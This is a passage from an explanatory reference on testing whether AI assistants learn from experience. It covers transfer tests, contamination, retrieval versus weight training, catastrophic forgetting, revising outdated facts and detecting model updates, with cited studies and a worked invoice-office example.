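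She also has to choose variants where the correction changes the answer. The firm's quarter differs from the calendar quarter only for work done in January, April, July and October, so a reset copy that follows the calendar gets the other eight months right. If experience adds 30 points in the four months that differ, a test spread evenly over the year would show a gain of only 10.

### Keeping answers out of the test set

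The manager should write the test tasks before the assistant starts work and keep them where it can't read them. She also has to avoid giving it the answers while it works. If she mentions in April that the autumn reminders go out at the end of October, the reminder task will test recall rather than transfer.

Before running the test, an evaluator can search the system's memory store for each answer. She can also calculate what copying alone would score by answering each test task with the answer to the most similar past task. If copying gets 70% of the test tasks right and the system gets 72%, the test tasks were too similar to past ones to show that the system did more than look up answers.

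Answers can also leak between test tasks if the assistant saves notes on one reminder task before it does the next, so each task should go to a read-only copy of the assistant. With public benchmarks, the model may have seen the questions in training, a problem the firm's own tasks avoid. Having seen them raises both the reset and stateful scores, so it is more likely to hide a gain than to create a false one.

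### Measuring transfer and the harm it can do

Transfer is the gain on tasks the system hasn't seen:

transfer = stateful score − reset score, on unseen tasks

Experience can also spoil tasks that the system would otherwise have done correctly, so the tester should report a second figure:

share made worse = tasks right in the reset run but wrong in the stateful run / all tasks

Suppose the reset run gets 60 of 100 variants right and the stateful run gets 68. The stateful run may have gained eight tasks and lost none, or gained 20 and lost 12. Transfer is 8 points either way, but in the second case somebody at the firm has to catch 12 errors that the assistant wouldn't have made without its notes. When tasks have graded scores, the median can help reveal losses that the average hides. Changes of −2, −1, −1, +1 and +18 have an average of +3 but a median of −1, because scores fell on three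 of the five tasks.

Some of these losses will be due to chance. If a second reset run misses five tasks that the first got right, chance alone can explain about five of the 12 losses.

To find out why memory hurt performance, *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) compares runs of the same task with and without memory. A language model looks for the first step where the run with memory diverges in a way that leads to failure. It then assigns a cause, such as applying a sound note outside its scope, following a sound note when the store held a better one, or a failure unrelated to memory. The model's instructions give the example of an agent whose note said to treat a light bulb's behaviour with caution. After a correct negative reading, the agent kept looking for circuit faults until the game clock ran out.

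A note may do harm only because the system retrieves it for the wrong tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on 12 rounds of code repair with recurring families of tasks. The experiment held the proposed skills, the decisions to accept them and the completed tasks fixed, and changed only which tasks could retrieve a skill. This change alone determined whether a skill useful in its own family improved or harmed overall performance. If the assistant's notes on British invoices damage its work for American clients, the manager should try restricting the notes to British invoices before she concludes that the lesson was bad.

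A final score can also miss part of the transfer. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies agents that edit and run machine-learning code under a fixed budget, and measures how earlier tasks change an agent's starting point and exploration as well as its result. If earlier tasks give an agent a better starting solution but it ends with the same one it would have reached without them, it has still transferred something, and it might have finished ahead with a smaller budget.

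### Why retrieval might need more experience

Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect weight learning to transfer better. Their general argument compares two systems that receive the same experience. The billing example near the start of this reference used their arithmetic.

A domain has k concepts, which form N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a correct combined answer. The concepts might be drugs and medical conditions, where the answer is how a drug affects a condition, or billing rules that interact on one invoice. A retrieval system and a system that learns by training both receive n solved pairs. The retrieval system stores them and shows a frozen model the most relevant ones for each question, while the other system trains on them.

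The argument assumes that the frozen model's accuracy on pairs missing from the store has a ceiling, a. This ceiling applies however the model uses the examples it retrieves, even if it reasons step by step. Xu and colleagues expect a to be well below 100% in specialised domains that the training data barely covered, such as a company's legal conventions or a new clinical protocol.

The retrieval system gets every stored pair right, and at most a share a of the others:

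accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

To reach a target accuracy T, the store must therefore hold at least this many pairs:

n ≥ N × (T − a) / (1 − a)

With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs. If the frozen model gets 60% of new pairs right, the store must hold at least 143 pairs (190 × 0.3/0.4 = 142.5) for the system to reach 90% overall. The system then gets those 143 right along with about 28 of the remaining 47, or 171 out of 190. With 40 concepts there are 780 pairs and the store must hold 585, so doubling the number of concepts roughly quadruples the experience required.

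For the trained system, the number of examples depends on how complicated the underlying rule is. If d measures that complexity, δ is the error rate the user will accept and β is the accepted chance of missing the target, a suitable learner needs on the order of

(d × log(1/δ) + log(1/β)) / δ

solved pairs. The number of concepts doesn't appear in this formula.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with remainder arithmetic. Each concept is a number, and the answer for a pair is the remainder when their product plus a secret constant c is divided by a prime number. Suppose the prime is 101 and the pair 7 and 9 has the answer 80. Since 7 × 9 is 63, c must be 17, so this one example is enough to work out the answer for every other pair. A frozen model that was bad at this arithmetic would have to store the answers to most of the pairs.

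### Where the bound vanishes

The requirement falls as the frozen model gets better at new pairs. For 190 pairs and a target of 90%:

| Frozen model's accuracy on new pairs | Pairs the store must hold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 171 |
| 40% | 159 |
| 60% | 143 |
| 80% | 95 |
| 88% | 32 |
| 90% or more | 0 |

The theorem no longer separates the two designs in the last row. Xu and colleagues accept that better prompts, better retrieval or a rule written in the context can put a model in that row.

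A tester can measure the ceiling by giving the frozen model its usual retrieved examples and asking about pairs outside the store. If the model gets 60 out of 100 right, the margin of error is about 10 points, and the requirement could be roughly 127 to 152 pairs. The measurement applies only to that model and set of prompts, so a vendor's next model could remove the gap without any change to the memory system.

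The formula for the trained side assumes a learner that already has the right family of rules. In the remainder example, the learner starts with the form "product plus a constant" and lacks only the constant, c. A frozen model given the same form and a calculator could find c from the same example, save it as a note and answer every pair. Ordinary training of a language model may also fall short of the ideal learner, as SEAL's baseline did when it trained on a passage and gained less than a point. Because the formula leaves out a constant factor, it doesn't give a number to compare with the 143.

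The ceiling is also low in domains where the answers for different pairs are unrelated. Seeing some answers reveals nothing about the rest, so a trained model would have to guess too. For domains with structure, Xu and colleagues can prove a gap in general only if the candidate rules disagree on a substantial share of pairs. Otherwise the ceiling has to be measured.

Xu and colleagues haven't compared the two designs on a frontier model with equal computing budgets, so the theorem is best read as a reason to run that experiment.

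### The four-way comparison

Xu and colleagues describe how to run it. An agent works in a domain for many sessions and meets each concept only in isolation. The tester then asks questions that combine two or more concepts in ways the agent hasn't seen. Four versions of the agent take part, all built on the same base model:

1. One retrieves records of past episodes.
2. One retrieves written summaries of rules.
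3. One trains its experience into its parameters.
4. One combines retrieval with training.

At the invoice firm, the assistant might learn from some invoices that the year starts in February, and from others that refunds take the code of the original work with an R in front. The test would include a refund issued in September for lift maintenance in July, which should be coded R-LM-2.

Each version gets two scores, one with its memory available and one with the relevant record or rule withheld. The four versions must also match in number of examples, computation for training and for answering, tokens, response time and storage.

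When the tester withholds the notes, a frozen version must fall back to its reset score, as explained with the wipe test. The scores with memory available therefore show which design is more useful. Xu and colleagues say their performance claim would be false in any domain where a frozen system with memory consistently matched an updating one on new combinations, given the same experience and resources.

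The proposed experiment differs from the theorem's setting, where both systems learn from solved pairs. In the experiment, the agent never sees a pair before the test, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the trained version to do well. To test the theorem itself, a tester should include some solved pairs in the sessions and keep the other pairs for the test.

*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests embodied agents in a similar way. Before each advanced task, an agent completes two related basic tasks, with six extra steps for exploration. It then either keeps those attempts in its context or learns skills from them. In a third setting, the agent skips the basic tasks. The paper treats success on the advanced task as a direct measure of continual learning. But a strong model could succeed without practice, so a better measure is how much the agent improves over the setting with no basic tasks.

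### Evidence for notes and for weights

Frozen models have shown transfer since at least 2023. *CLIN* (2023) describes an agent from the Allen Institute for AI that keeps a written memory and never updates its parameters. Its tasks, such as growing a plant, come from a simulated world called ScienceWorld. Memory from earlier tasks raised its score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 points on new tasks. Updating the memory during further attempts added another 17 points in the new environments and 7 on the new tasks, but those gains don't count as transfer because they came from practice in those same environments and tasks.

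Memento, a research agent from 2025, gives a language model with frozen weights a memory of past cases. The memory added 4.7 to 9.6 points on tasks outside the distribution of the earlier tasks. But one form of Memento also trains a small neural network to choose which cases to show the model, so a gain from that form wouldn't show that the written records alone caused it.

The most direct evidence in Xu and colleagues' review for storing what agents learn in weights is ParamMem, by Yao and colleagues (2026). It compared agents that stored reflections on their own work externally with agents that stored them in parameters. The parametric version did better, and its lead was larger on types of question the agents hadn't practised, as the theorem would predict. However, Xu and colleagues call the result directional because it didn't come from a general comparison with matched computation.

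Other studies don't consistently favour either training a model or supplying information in its context window. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) gave the same models the same few examples, either in the context window or as training data, and found similar performance on unfamiliar kinds of input. Ovadia and colleagues (2024) found retrieval particularly effective for adding facts. In a 2026 study of questions that require several new facts, retrieval helped a lot, but fine-tuning reached the highest overall accuracy.

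In a paper on what they call latent learning, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) argue that a memory of episodes complements learning in weights by letting a model reuse experience flexibly. Xu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that ideal retrieval can let a frozen model use abilities already in its weights. In that case, the ceiling approaches 100% and the theorem no longer applies. Real products don't have ideal retrieval, so in practice it matters how much of that ability their search lets the model use.

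Together, these results are decent evidence that written memory can transfer, and weaker evidence that weights transfer better than written memory does. Anyone choosing between the two for a particular job would still have to test both on it.

### Reusable parts in the task stream

Whether a benchmark can detect transfer depends on what its tasks share. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built "compositional" streams, in which later tasks are designed to reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. They compared these with "naive" streams, which don't guarantee reuse, on coding, web research and language reasoning. None of the memory designs they tested changed the model's weights.

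The compositional streams separated good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the naive streams, which did little to separate them. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made performance worse. A compositional stream is therefore a good test of whether a system can transfer at all, but the result will probably overstate the benefit in an office whose tasks have less in common.

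A public listing of Shu and colleagues' results gives 66.7% accuracy on a compositional stream of coding problems and 44.5% on a naive one. The listing has no reset scores, so the compositional stream's problems may simply be easier. On held-out coding problems, the listed accuracy is 71.7% after the compositional stream and 70.8% after the naive one.

### Skill libraries against plain history

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included reset runs. It arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics) from easier to harder, so that later tasks could draw on skills from earlier ones. The finance tasks, for example, move from calculation to market analysis, then strategic decisions. By one automated measure, 69.5% of the eligible tasks needed at least one core skill that had already come up.

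After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skill files. In the independent condition, the software erased the agent's history and skills before every task. Across three models and five fields, keeping the history and skills raised the average score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, with improvements in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field.

Guan and colleagues also report a score that excludes tasks where either condition failed to produce a valid output, and this can change the conclusion. Across all law tasks, GPT-4o's average fell slightly with experience, from 0.286 to 0.280, but it rose from 0.325 to 0.395 when those tasks were excluded. Users still encounter the failed outputs, so the score over all tasks should come first.

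To find out what the skill files contributed, they tested two of the models in three fields with a version that kept the full history and feedback but couldn't write skills:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.469 |
| History and feedback, no skill files | 0.585 |
| History, feedback and skill files | 0.582 |

On average, writing skill files gave no improvement over keeping the plain history. Skill files led in five of six comparisons on tasks with one exact answer and tied in the other. On open-ended tasks, the plain history led in five of six, perhaps because a fixed procedure pushes the agent towards its earlier solutions. Retrieval may not be a good substitute for the full history. In an online discussion of *ContinualSkillBench*, someone who appears to be on the research team said that a version that searched its past attempts did worse in preliminary tests than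 one that kept everything in context.

Some of the gain may have little to do with skill at the work. With experience, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on the exact-answer healthcare tasks, and the version without skill files also reached 86%. The model may have learned some medicine from the feedback, or just the benchmark's answer format. Telling the independent version the required format in advance would distinguish these explanations. All the runs used one fixed task order per field, so the results don't show how much the gain depends on that order.

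GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but reused them less often, so a growing library is poor evidence of transfer. A tester who can see the skill files should count how often the system uses them in later tasks.

### From one worked example to new variants

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests new variants of known tasks more directly. It has 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms or translating code between programming languages, chosen because an agent usually fails them without instructions but can do them with instructions written by a person. Each task has two to six instances with different data, 100 in all. A model sees one instance of a task and writes a skill. A separate agent, always running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then uses that skill to attempt all of that task's instances.

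Six models wrote skills by four methods. These range from writing a skill in one pass to revising it with hints from a teacher that has the human instructions. The percentages are averages over the six models:

| Category | No skill | Learned skills, worst to best method | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 8.0 | 34.7–39.3 | 81.3 |
| Information retrieval | 28.3 | 23.9–32.5 | 55.0 |
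| Productivity tools | 0.0 | 30.9–53.5 | 75.6 |
| Data and analytics | 14.7 | 20.9–28.9 | 83.3 |
| Content and creative | 0.0 | 14.4–30.0 | 66.7 |
| Utilities and other | 16.7 | 4.2–15.3 | 65.0 |
| All tasks | 10.2 | 27.3–31.1 | 74.5 |

Overall, the learned skills added 17 to 21 points. They did about as well on new instances as on the one the model had seen, or slightly better, so they transferred to new variants and weren't just records of a single answer. Every model involved was frozen. But the skills often left out something essential, and the best pairing of model and method reached 38.8%, which closes only about 45% of the gap between no skill and a human-written one.

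In the utilities category, all four methods did worse than using no skill. That category has only two tasks, organising messy files and running a temperature simulation, so the exact figures are weak evidence. Still, an average over all 20 tasks would have hidden this drop in performance.

More examples didn't produce better rules, either. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote skills for the productivity tasks in one pass, accuracy was 56.7% with skills written from one example, 23.3% with three and 27.8% with five. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model given several examples writes broader and vaguer instructions. This was a small side experiment, but it is a reason not to treat the number of stored pairs in the theorem as a measure of what a real system has understood.

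### Who found the rule

A system that only copies past answers will fail on the July invoice and the reminders, so a clear gain on tasks like these is good evidence that it is using something more abstract. The gain doesn't show where that abstraction is stored, because one sentence in a memory store can enable a frozen model to complete all three tasks. A model trained on the corrected April invoices may have learned only that April goes with the number 1, and it would fail on July even though its weights had changed.

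In the example, the manager stated the rule herself, so the assistant only had to save and apply it. To test whether the assistant can find a rule, she can correct the codes for April, July and October without explaining why, leave the correct codes for other months unchanged, and then ask for a January invoice and the reminder dates. Those codes are enough to work out when the firm's year starts. If the assistant writes a code ending in 4 for January and schedules the third-quarter reminders for 31 October, it has probably worked out the rule from the examples. A frozen model could also do this by comparing its saved invoices and writing down what they have in common.

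## Checking that old skills are kept and outdated facts revised

An assistant that passes the transfer test may have lost other abilities while learning. Suppose the vendor trains it on a month of the firm's refunds, and it then starts getting ordinary invoices wrong. It handles refunds better, but the firm may be worse off overall. A retention test is meant to detect losses like this. The manager also needs to check that the assistant has stopped using information that is no longer true.

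### Why training on one task can damage another

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. Take a tiny network with two weights, a and b:

output = a × x₁ + b × x₂

Task one requires an output of 2 when both inputs are 1, and the weights a = 1 and b = 1 produce it. Task two requires an output of 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Training on task two alone raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, because b has no effect when its input is 0. The network now gets task two right, but its output on task one has gone from 2 to 4.

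The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity. Training missed that solution because it didn't include the error on task one. Replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones, includes that error. But Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the more a model learns, the more old material has to be replayed.

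A frozen model keeps its built-in skills automatically, so retention is a demanding test only for systems that learn in the strict sense. A vendor could truthfully advertise "no forgetting" for any assistant that runs on a frozen model. A perfect retention score means little until the tester knows that the weights have changed and that the system learned something from the change.

A product with a frozen model can still get worse at old tasks if its notes are misleading. To check, the manager can repeat the test with memory switched off. If the old scores return, the notes caused the loss. If they don't, the vendor has changed the weights or some other part of the product. Finding the same loss on a fresh account suggests that the change affects all customers.

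### Filling in a table of scores

The manager needs three kinds of probe, which are fixed sets of test tasks:

- *Earlier tasks* are jobs the assistant has already learned at the firm, such as dating British invoices.
- *General ability* covers work it could do from the start, such as summarising a contract.
- *Safe behaviour* covers what it should refuse to do, such as changing a supplier's bank details because an email asks it to.

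She runs every probe on a read-only copy, before the first block of experience and again after each block. In this invented example, the assistant learns date formats, then accounting codes, then refunds, and the scores are percentages:

| Tested | Dates (task one) | Codes (task two) | Refunds (task three) | General ability | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any block | 50 | 30 | 35 | 70 | 98 |
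| After dates | 80 | 31 | 36 | 70 | 98 |
| After codes | 73 | 78 | 40 | 69 | 96 |
| After refunds | 65 | 74 | 82 | 66 | 91 |

Backward transfer, a measure that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017, summarises what later learning did to earlier tasks. If R(i, k) is the score on task k after block i, and there are K blocks, it is:

backward transfer = the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over tasks 1 to K − 1

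The score on task one fell from 80 to 65 and the score on task two from 78 to 74, so backward transfer, the average change, is (−15 − 4)/2 = −9.5 points. The average excludes the last task because nothing came after it. Backward transfer is negative when the system has forgotten earlier skills and positive when later experience has improved them.

Backward transfer leaves out general ability and safe behaviour, which had no training block of their own, so the manager has to compare those columns of the table with the first row. In the example, failures on the safety probes rose from 2% to 9%, which could matter more to the firm than the date formats. Backward transfer can also look good when a system has learned little or nothing. If the date score had gone from 50 to 51 and stayed there, task one would show no forgetting.

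Small losses may be noise. With 100 tasks in each probe and no pairing, the margin of error on each change is about 12 points. The 15-point fall on dates exceeds that margin, but the 4-point fall on codes is within it.

Sometimes a system seems to have forgotten something when only the format of its answers has changed. In their comparison of methods, Harrington and colleagues give no credit for an answer in the wrong format, because they want to measure knowledge and format together. To find out which the system lost, a tester can re-mark the failed answers by hand.

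### Updating only a few parameters

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by changing as few parameters as possible. They replaced one layer of a small, 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up 32 slots in each of four parallel searches. The table is called a memory layer, but its slots contain trained parameters and no text, so updating them counts as learning in the strict sense.

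Updating every slot that the model looked up still caused forgetting, since some slots do general work such as helping with grammar. The method therefore gives each slot a score:

score = share of this batch's lookups × log( / (background batches that use the slot + 1))

The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary training text, where a batch is the group of texts used in one training step. Suppose a slot accounts for 5% of the lookups for a new fact but also appears in every background batch. Its score is 0.05 × log(1001/1001), or 0. A second slot accounts for 2% of the lookups but appears in only 9 background batches, so its score is 0.02 × log(1001/10), or about 0.09. The method updates the second slot but not the first. In the main experiment, it updated only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step.

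The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, from several paraphrases of each. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions that it had partly been able to answer before:

| Training method | Fall in score on old questions |
|---|---|
| Full training of all weights | 89% |
| Adapter | 71% |
| Sparse training of selected slots | 11% |

These are relative falls, and all three methods learned about the same amount of new knowledge. Each method used the training procedure that suited it best, but sparse training also caused less forgetting when all three used the same one. The adapter result shows that leaving the main weights fixed doesn't protect old skills while the adapter is switched on, although an operator can recover those skills by switching it off.

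The appendix also shows why a tester has to look at learning and forgetting together. With a simpler training procedure, full training gave these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the size of each training step increased:

| Step size | New facts | Old questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

The first row has the best retention, probably because the steps were too small to teach the model anything. Steps ten times larger than those in the last row broke the model, and both scores fell to zero.

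The main experiments covered only factual questions on a small model, and Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues accept that retrieval is the natural solution for such questions today. The newer *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models, which would make the method easier to adopt. It again reports little forgetting, whereas training the full model taught it little and severely damaged its performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

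### Training a model on its own answers

Another way to reduce forgetting is to change what the model trains on. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate text that someone else wrote, which may be very different from what the model would write. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both student and teacher:

1. The student sees only a question and writes an answer.
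2. The teacher sees the question and an expert's worked answer, and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible token at every point in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The model thus learns to do without the example what it could already do with it. On tool-use questions, the untrained model got 42% right alone and 100% with a worked answer in view, so with the answer in view, it could act as a good teacher. By a standard measure, the teacher's outputs were also only about half as far from the original model's as a conventionally fine-tuned model's were, which probably helps to preserve old skills. SIEVE similarly aimed to train a model to do without written rules what it could do with them.

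Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. It learned each skill and kept the others when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning, its score on each skill dropped once training moved to the next.

Shenfeld and colleagues also checked general ability by averaging scores on six benchmarks, which covered common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and programming. Training on a single skill caused no significant loss with self-distillation, but a substantial one with ordinary fine-tuning. They still list some loss of earlier abilities as a limitation. None of the six benchmarks tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so the good average is not evidence that safe behaviour survives.

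Training can even damage the skill it is meant to improve. Shenfeld and colleagues took a model that reasons at length before answering and trained it on medical questions whose answers didn't include the reasoning:

| Model | Medical questions right | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| After self-distillation | 43.7% | 4,180 |

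Ordinary fine-tuning apparently taught the model to give short answers, which weakened its reasoning. A tester can record answer length without running extra tests, and a sudden drop is a reason to check for lost skills.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on a model that can learn well from an example in its context. On the science questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion.

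*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the reduced forgetting. It represents reasoning as a route through a network of steps, most of them easy and a few hard. If the teacher's hint names only the hard steps, training changes the model only at those steps. Training it to imitate a complete solution changes every step on the route, including easy ones that earlier tasks also use.

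Their proof assumes that related tasks never need different hard steps from the same point, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. This excludes one of the cases businesses care about most, where an answer that used to be correct is now wrong.

### Memory stores forget too

Storing experience as text avoids overwriting weights, but old and new records still have to share the limited space in the context window. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls it "functional forgetting" when an old record is intact but the search retrieves other records instead.

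Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, measured this with a frozen model, Qwen-Plus. Their agent practised 200 instances of one task, then 200 of another, writing to the same memory store. They tested it on 100 separate instances of each task and averaged two runs.

One pair of tasks came from BabyAI, a simple grid world. Task A mixed going to objects, picking them up and opening doors, while task B was always to find an object. After each attempt, a language model wrote about three short lessons. The experiment compared three ways of organising them, each of which put about three lessons into the context at a time. The percentages are success rates on task A, and backward transfer is the second score minus the first, in points:

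| How the store kept lessons | After learning A | After also learning B | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lessons from one attempt together | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |
| Each lesson separately | 75.5% | 65.5% | −10.0 |
| Each lesson separately, with a new search every four steps | 70.0% | 73.0% | +3.0 |

Without any memory, the model succeeded on 70% of task A. When it used separate lessons, its score first rose and later fell below 70%, even though every lesson from task A was still in the store. Task B had added many near-identical lessons about searching the grid, and memory searches during task A often returned those instead.

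With so few tests, the 10-point fall has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the two smaller differences could easily be noise. Still, the inspected searches support the explanation. Deleting the lessons from task B should also restore the old score, whereas undoing a weight update requires a saved copy of the earlier model.

Hu, Long and Wang emphasise that the store with the worst forgetting also had the best transfer to task B. Experience of task A raised its score there by 15 points, from 32% to 47%. But the model scored 49% on task B with no memory, so the gain only recovered most of the 17 points lost by using the store. Keeping each attempt's lessons together gave a smaller rise, from 46% to 55%, but a higher final score.

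The form of the stored memories also matters. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, task A was to put an object somewhere and task B was to put a *clean* object somewhere. Complete transcripts of task A lowered the score on task B from 80.5% to 71.0%, apparently because they showed the agent a procedure without the cleaning step. Short lessons raised the task B score from 65.5% to 72.0%. With transcripts, success dropped by 26 points on the hard instances, which the model had failed without memory, and rose by about 5 points on the rest.

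### Dropping what is no longer true

Perfect retention would be a fault in an assistant whose firm has changed its rules. Suppose the firm replaces its window-cleaning code, WC, with CL on 1 October and keeps every other code. The manager corrects each mistake as usual and records three things:

- *Time to detect* is the number of affected invoices until the assistant first uses CL or asks whether the code has changed.
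- *Time to recover* is the number until it uses CL reliably.
- *Damage to unchanged facts* is the fall in its score on all the other codes.

If the assistant uses WC on the first three invoices, CL on the fourth and fifth, WC on the sixth, and CL from then on, it detects the change on the fourth invoice and recovers on the seventh. If its score on the other codes falls from 95% to 88%, the damage is 7 points. If the system learns by training, she should count days as well as invoices, because the system can't change until the vendor's next update.

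She should ask again a week later in different words, since the old invoices are still in the store and a new search may return one. Asking the assistant to correct a September invoice is another good check, because WC is still the right code for that month. It also helps to compare the assistant with a reset copy that never learned WC, since the assistant may do worse than the copy until it adjusts to the change.

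Changes that cause no error are the hardest to detect. In Continual Learning Bench, for example, the old price column stayed in place after the database migration.

A low score on a public benchmark can result from a conflict between sources rather than a failure to revise. Hu and colleagues built the FactConsolidation dataset for the selective-forgetting test in MemoryAgentBench. *CMI-Mem* (2026) cautions that one part of the dataset rewards an agent for following a fact planted in its memory even when that fact contradicts the real world. An agent may therefore score low because the model trusted its general knowledge, not because the memory system lost the update. Private accounting codes avoid this problem because the model has no prior knowledge of them.

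A revised fact should also change the answers that depend on it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training a model on new facts about natural disasters in 2025, then asking indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. The model answered 98% of these correctly after self-distillation and 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. Without either kind of training, it answered 100% correctly when the software always supplied the correct article. Real searches are less reliable, but for facts that change often, it is hard for training to outperform a well-kept store.

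### Eight methods under four kinds of change

Harrington and colleagues compared eight ways of updating a system after different kinds of change. Most of their tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Method | How it updates the system |
|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites the instructions after reflecting on mistakes |
| ACE | Edits a written playbook |
| SFT | Trains all weights to imitate correct answers |
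| SDFT | Trains all weights by self-distillation, with the model from the previous stage as teacher |
| GRPO | Trains all weights by reinforcement learning on groups of the model's own scored answers |
| SDPO | Trains all weights to prefer the model's better answers to its worse ones |
| Cartridges | Compresses documents into a small trained component beside a frozen model |
| In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights for each input, then resets them |

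No method did best throughout:

| Kind of change | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| New subject areas | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT |
| Individual facts change | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | GRPO |
| A slow, noisy trend | Predicting share prices from annual reports, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT on future years; Cartridges was steadiest |
| The agent's own actions change its surroundings | Chains of linked tasks in web applications | No clear winner, since only ACE and SFT took part |

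On new subject areas, SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. GEPA shows why the table of scores needs a row for every stage. Its finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage and lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage, although the model's weights never changed.

At each stage, the fact-change test paired 50 changed facts with 50 unchanged ones. GEPA did best on the changed facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT appeared to do much more damage, as its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on the changed facts by an average of 1.6 points without a matching loss on the unchanged ones.

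Harrington and colleagues then found that many of the Wikipedia edits only changed formatting. They removed those edits, gave partial credit for partly correct answers, and reran the test. SDFT no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO still had the best overall result, reaching about 0.22 on the changed facts in the last stage while its score on unchanged facts held steady. SDPO also reached 0.22, up from 0.17 at the start, but both methods still got most of the changed facts wrong.

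For the share-price test, the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years increased to about 62%, while GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse on future years. But 2020 was the last year in the data, so SDFT's final figure can be based on only 50 reports. Its margin of error is about 13 points, so it may be no better than chance.

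In the web tasks, each step depended on the previous step's result, such as creating an email label, renaming it and then applying it. On three-step chains, ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and SFT raised the 8-billion-parameter model's from zero to 40.0%. SFT's gain was larger, but it trained on a stronger model's successful attempts, whereas ACE's playbook came from the agent's own attempts. The two results therefore can't show whether weights or notes make better use of the same experience.

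## Establishing whether the model's weights change in deployment

Harrington and colleagues knew which of their methods changed a model's weights because they did the training themselves. The office manager can't inspect her assistant's weights, and the other tests can only suggest that they have changed. She can look for a change more directly, but she first needs to know which kind to look for, because weights can change for several reasons and most are unrelated to her firm.

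### Kinds of update

| Kind of update | What changes | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | Whose experience caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled new release | The whole model | Until the next release, often months | Every customer | Mostly the developer's own training data, perhaps with past users' chats |
| Frequent retraining on pooled usage | The model's weights | Until the next version, which builds on it | Every customer | All users together |
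| Adapter for one customer | A small set of extra parameters | Until the vendor retrains or removes it | That customer | That customer |
| Test-time training | Some of the weights | Until the document or session ends | That session | The text in that session |
| Trained retrieval policy | Values that decide which records the model sees | Until further experience changes them or somebody deletes them | Everyone who shares the store | Everyone who shares the store |

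The manager's claim that the model has learned from her firm's corrections clearly fits only the customer adapter. A new release could fix the date format on her invoices even if the vendor had never trained on her corrections. With pooled retraining, her corrections may have contributed, but so may those of every other customer.

### Retraining on everyone's usage

Cursor has published the most detail about retraining a product on its use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains it on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion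 is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p)

At a 40% chance this comes to 0.15, so the model should show the suggestion. At 10% it comes to −0.15, so it should show nothing. The two options break even at 25%.

Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both percentages are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer. Much of what the model learned was when not to make a suggestion, and a tester asking it for facts would not notice that change.

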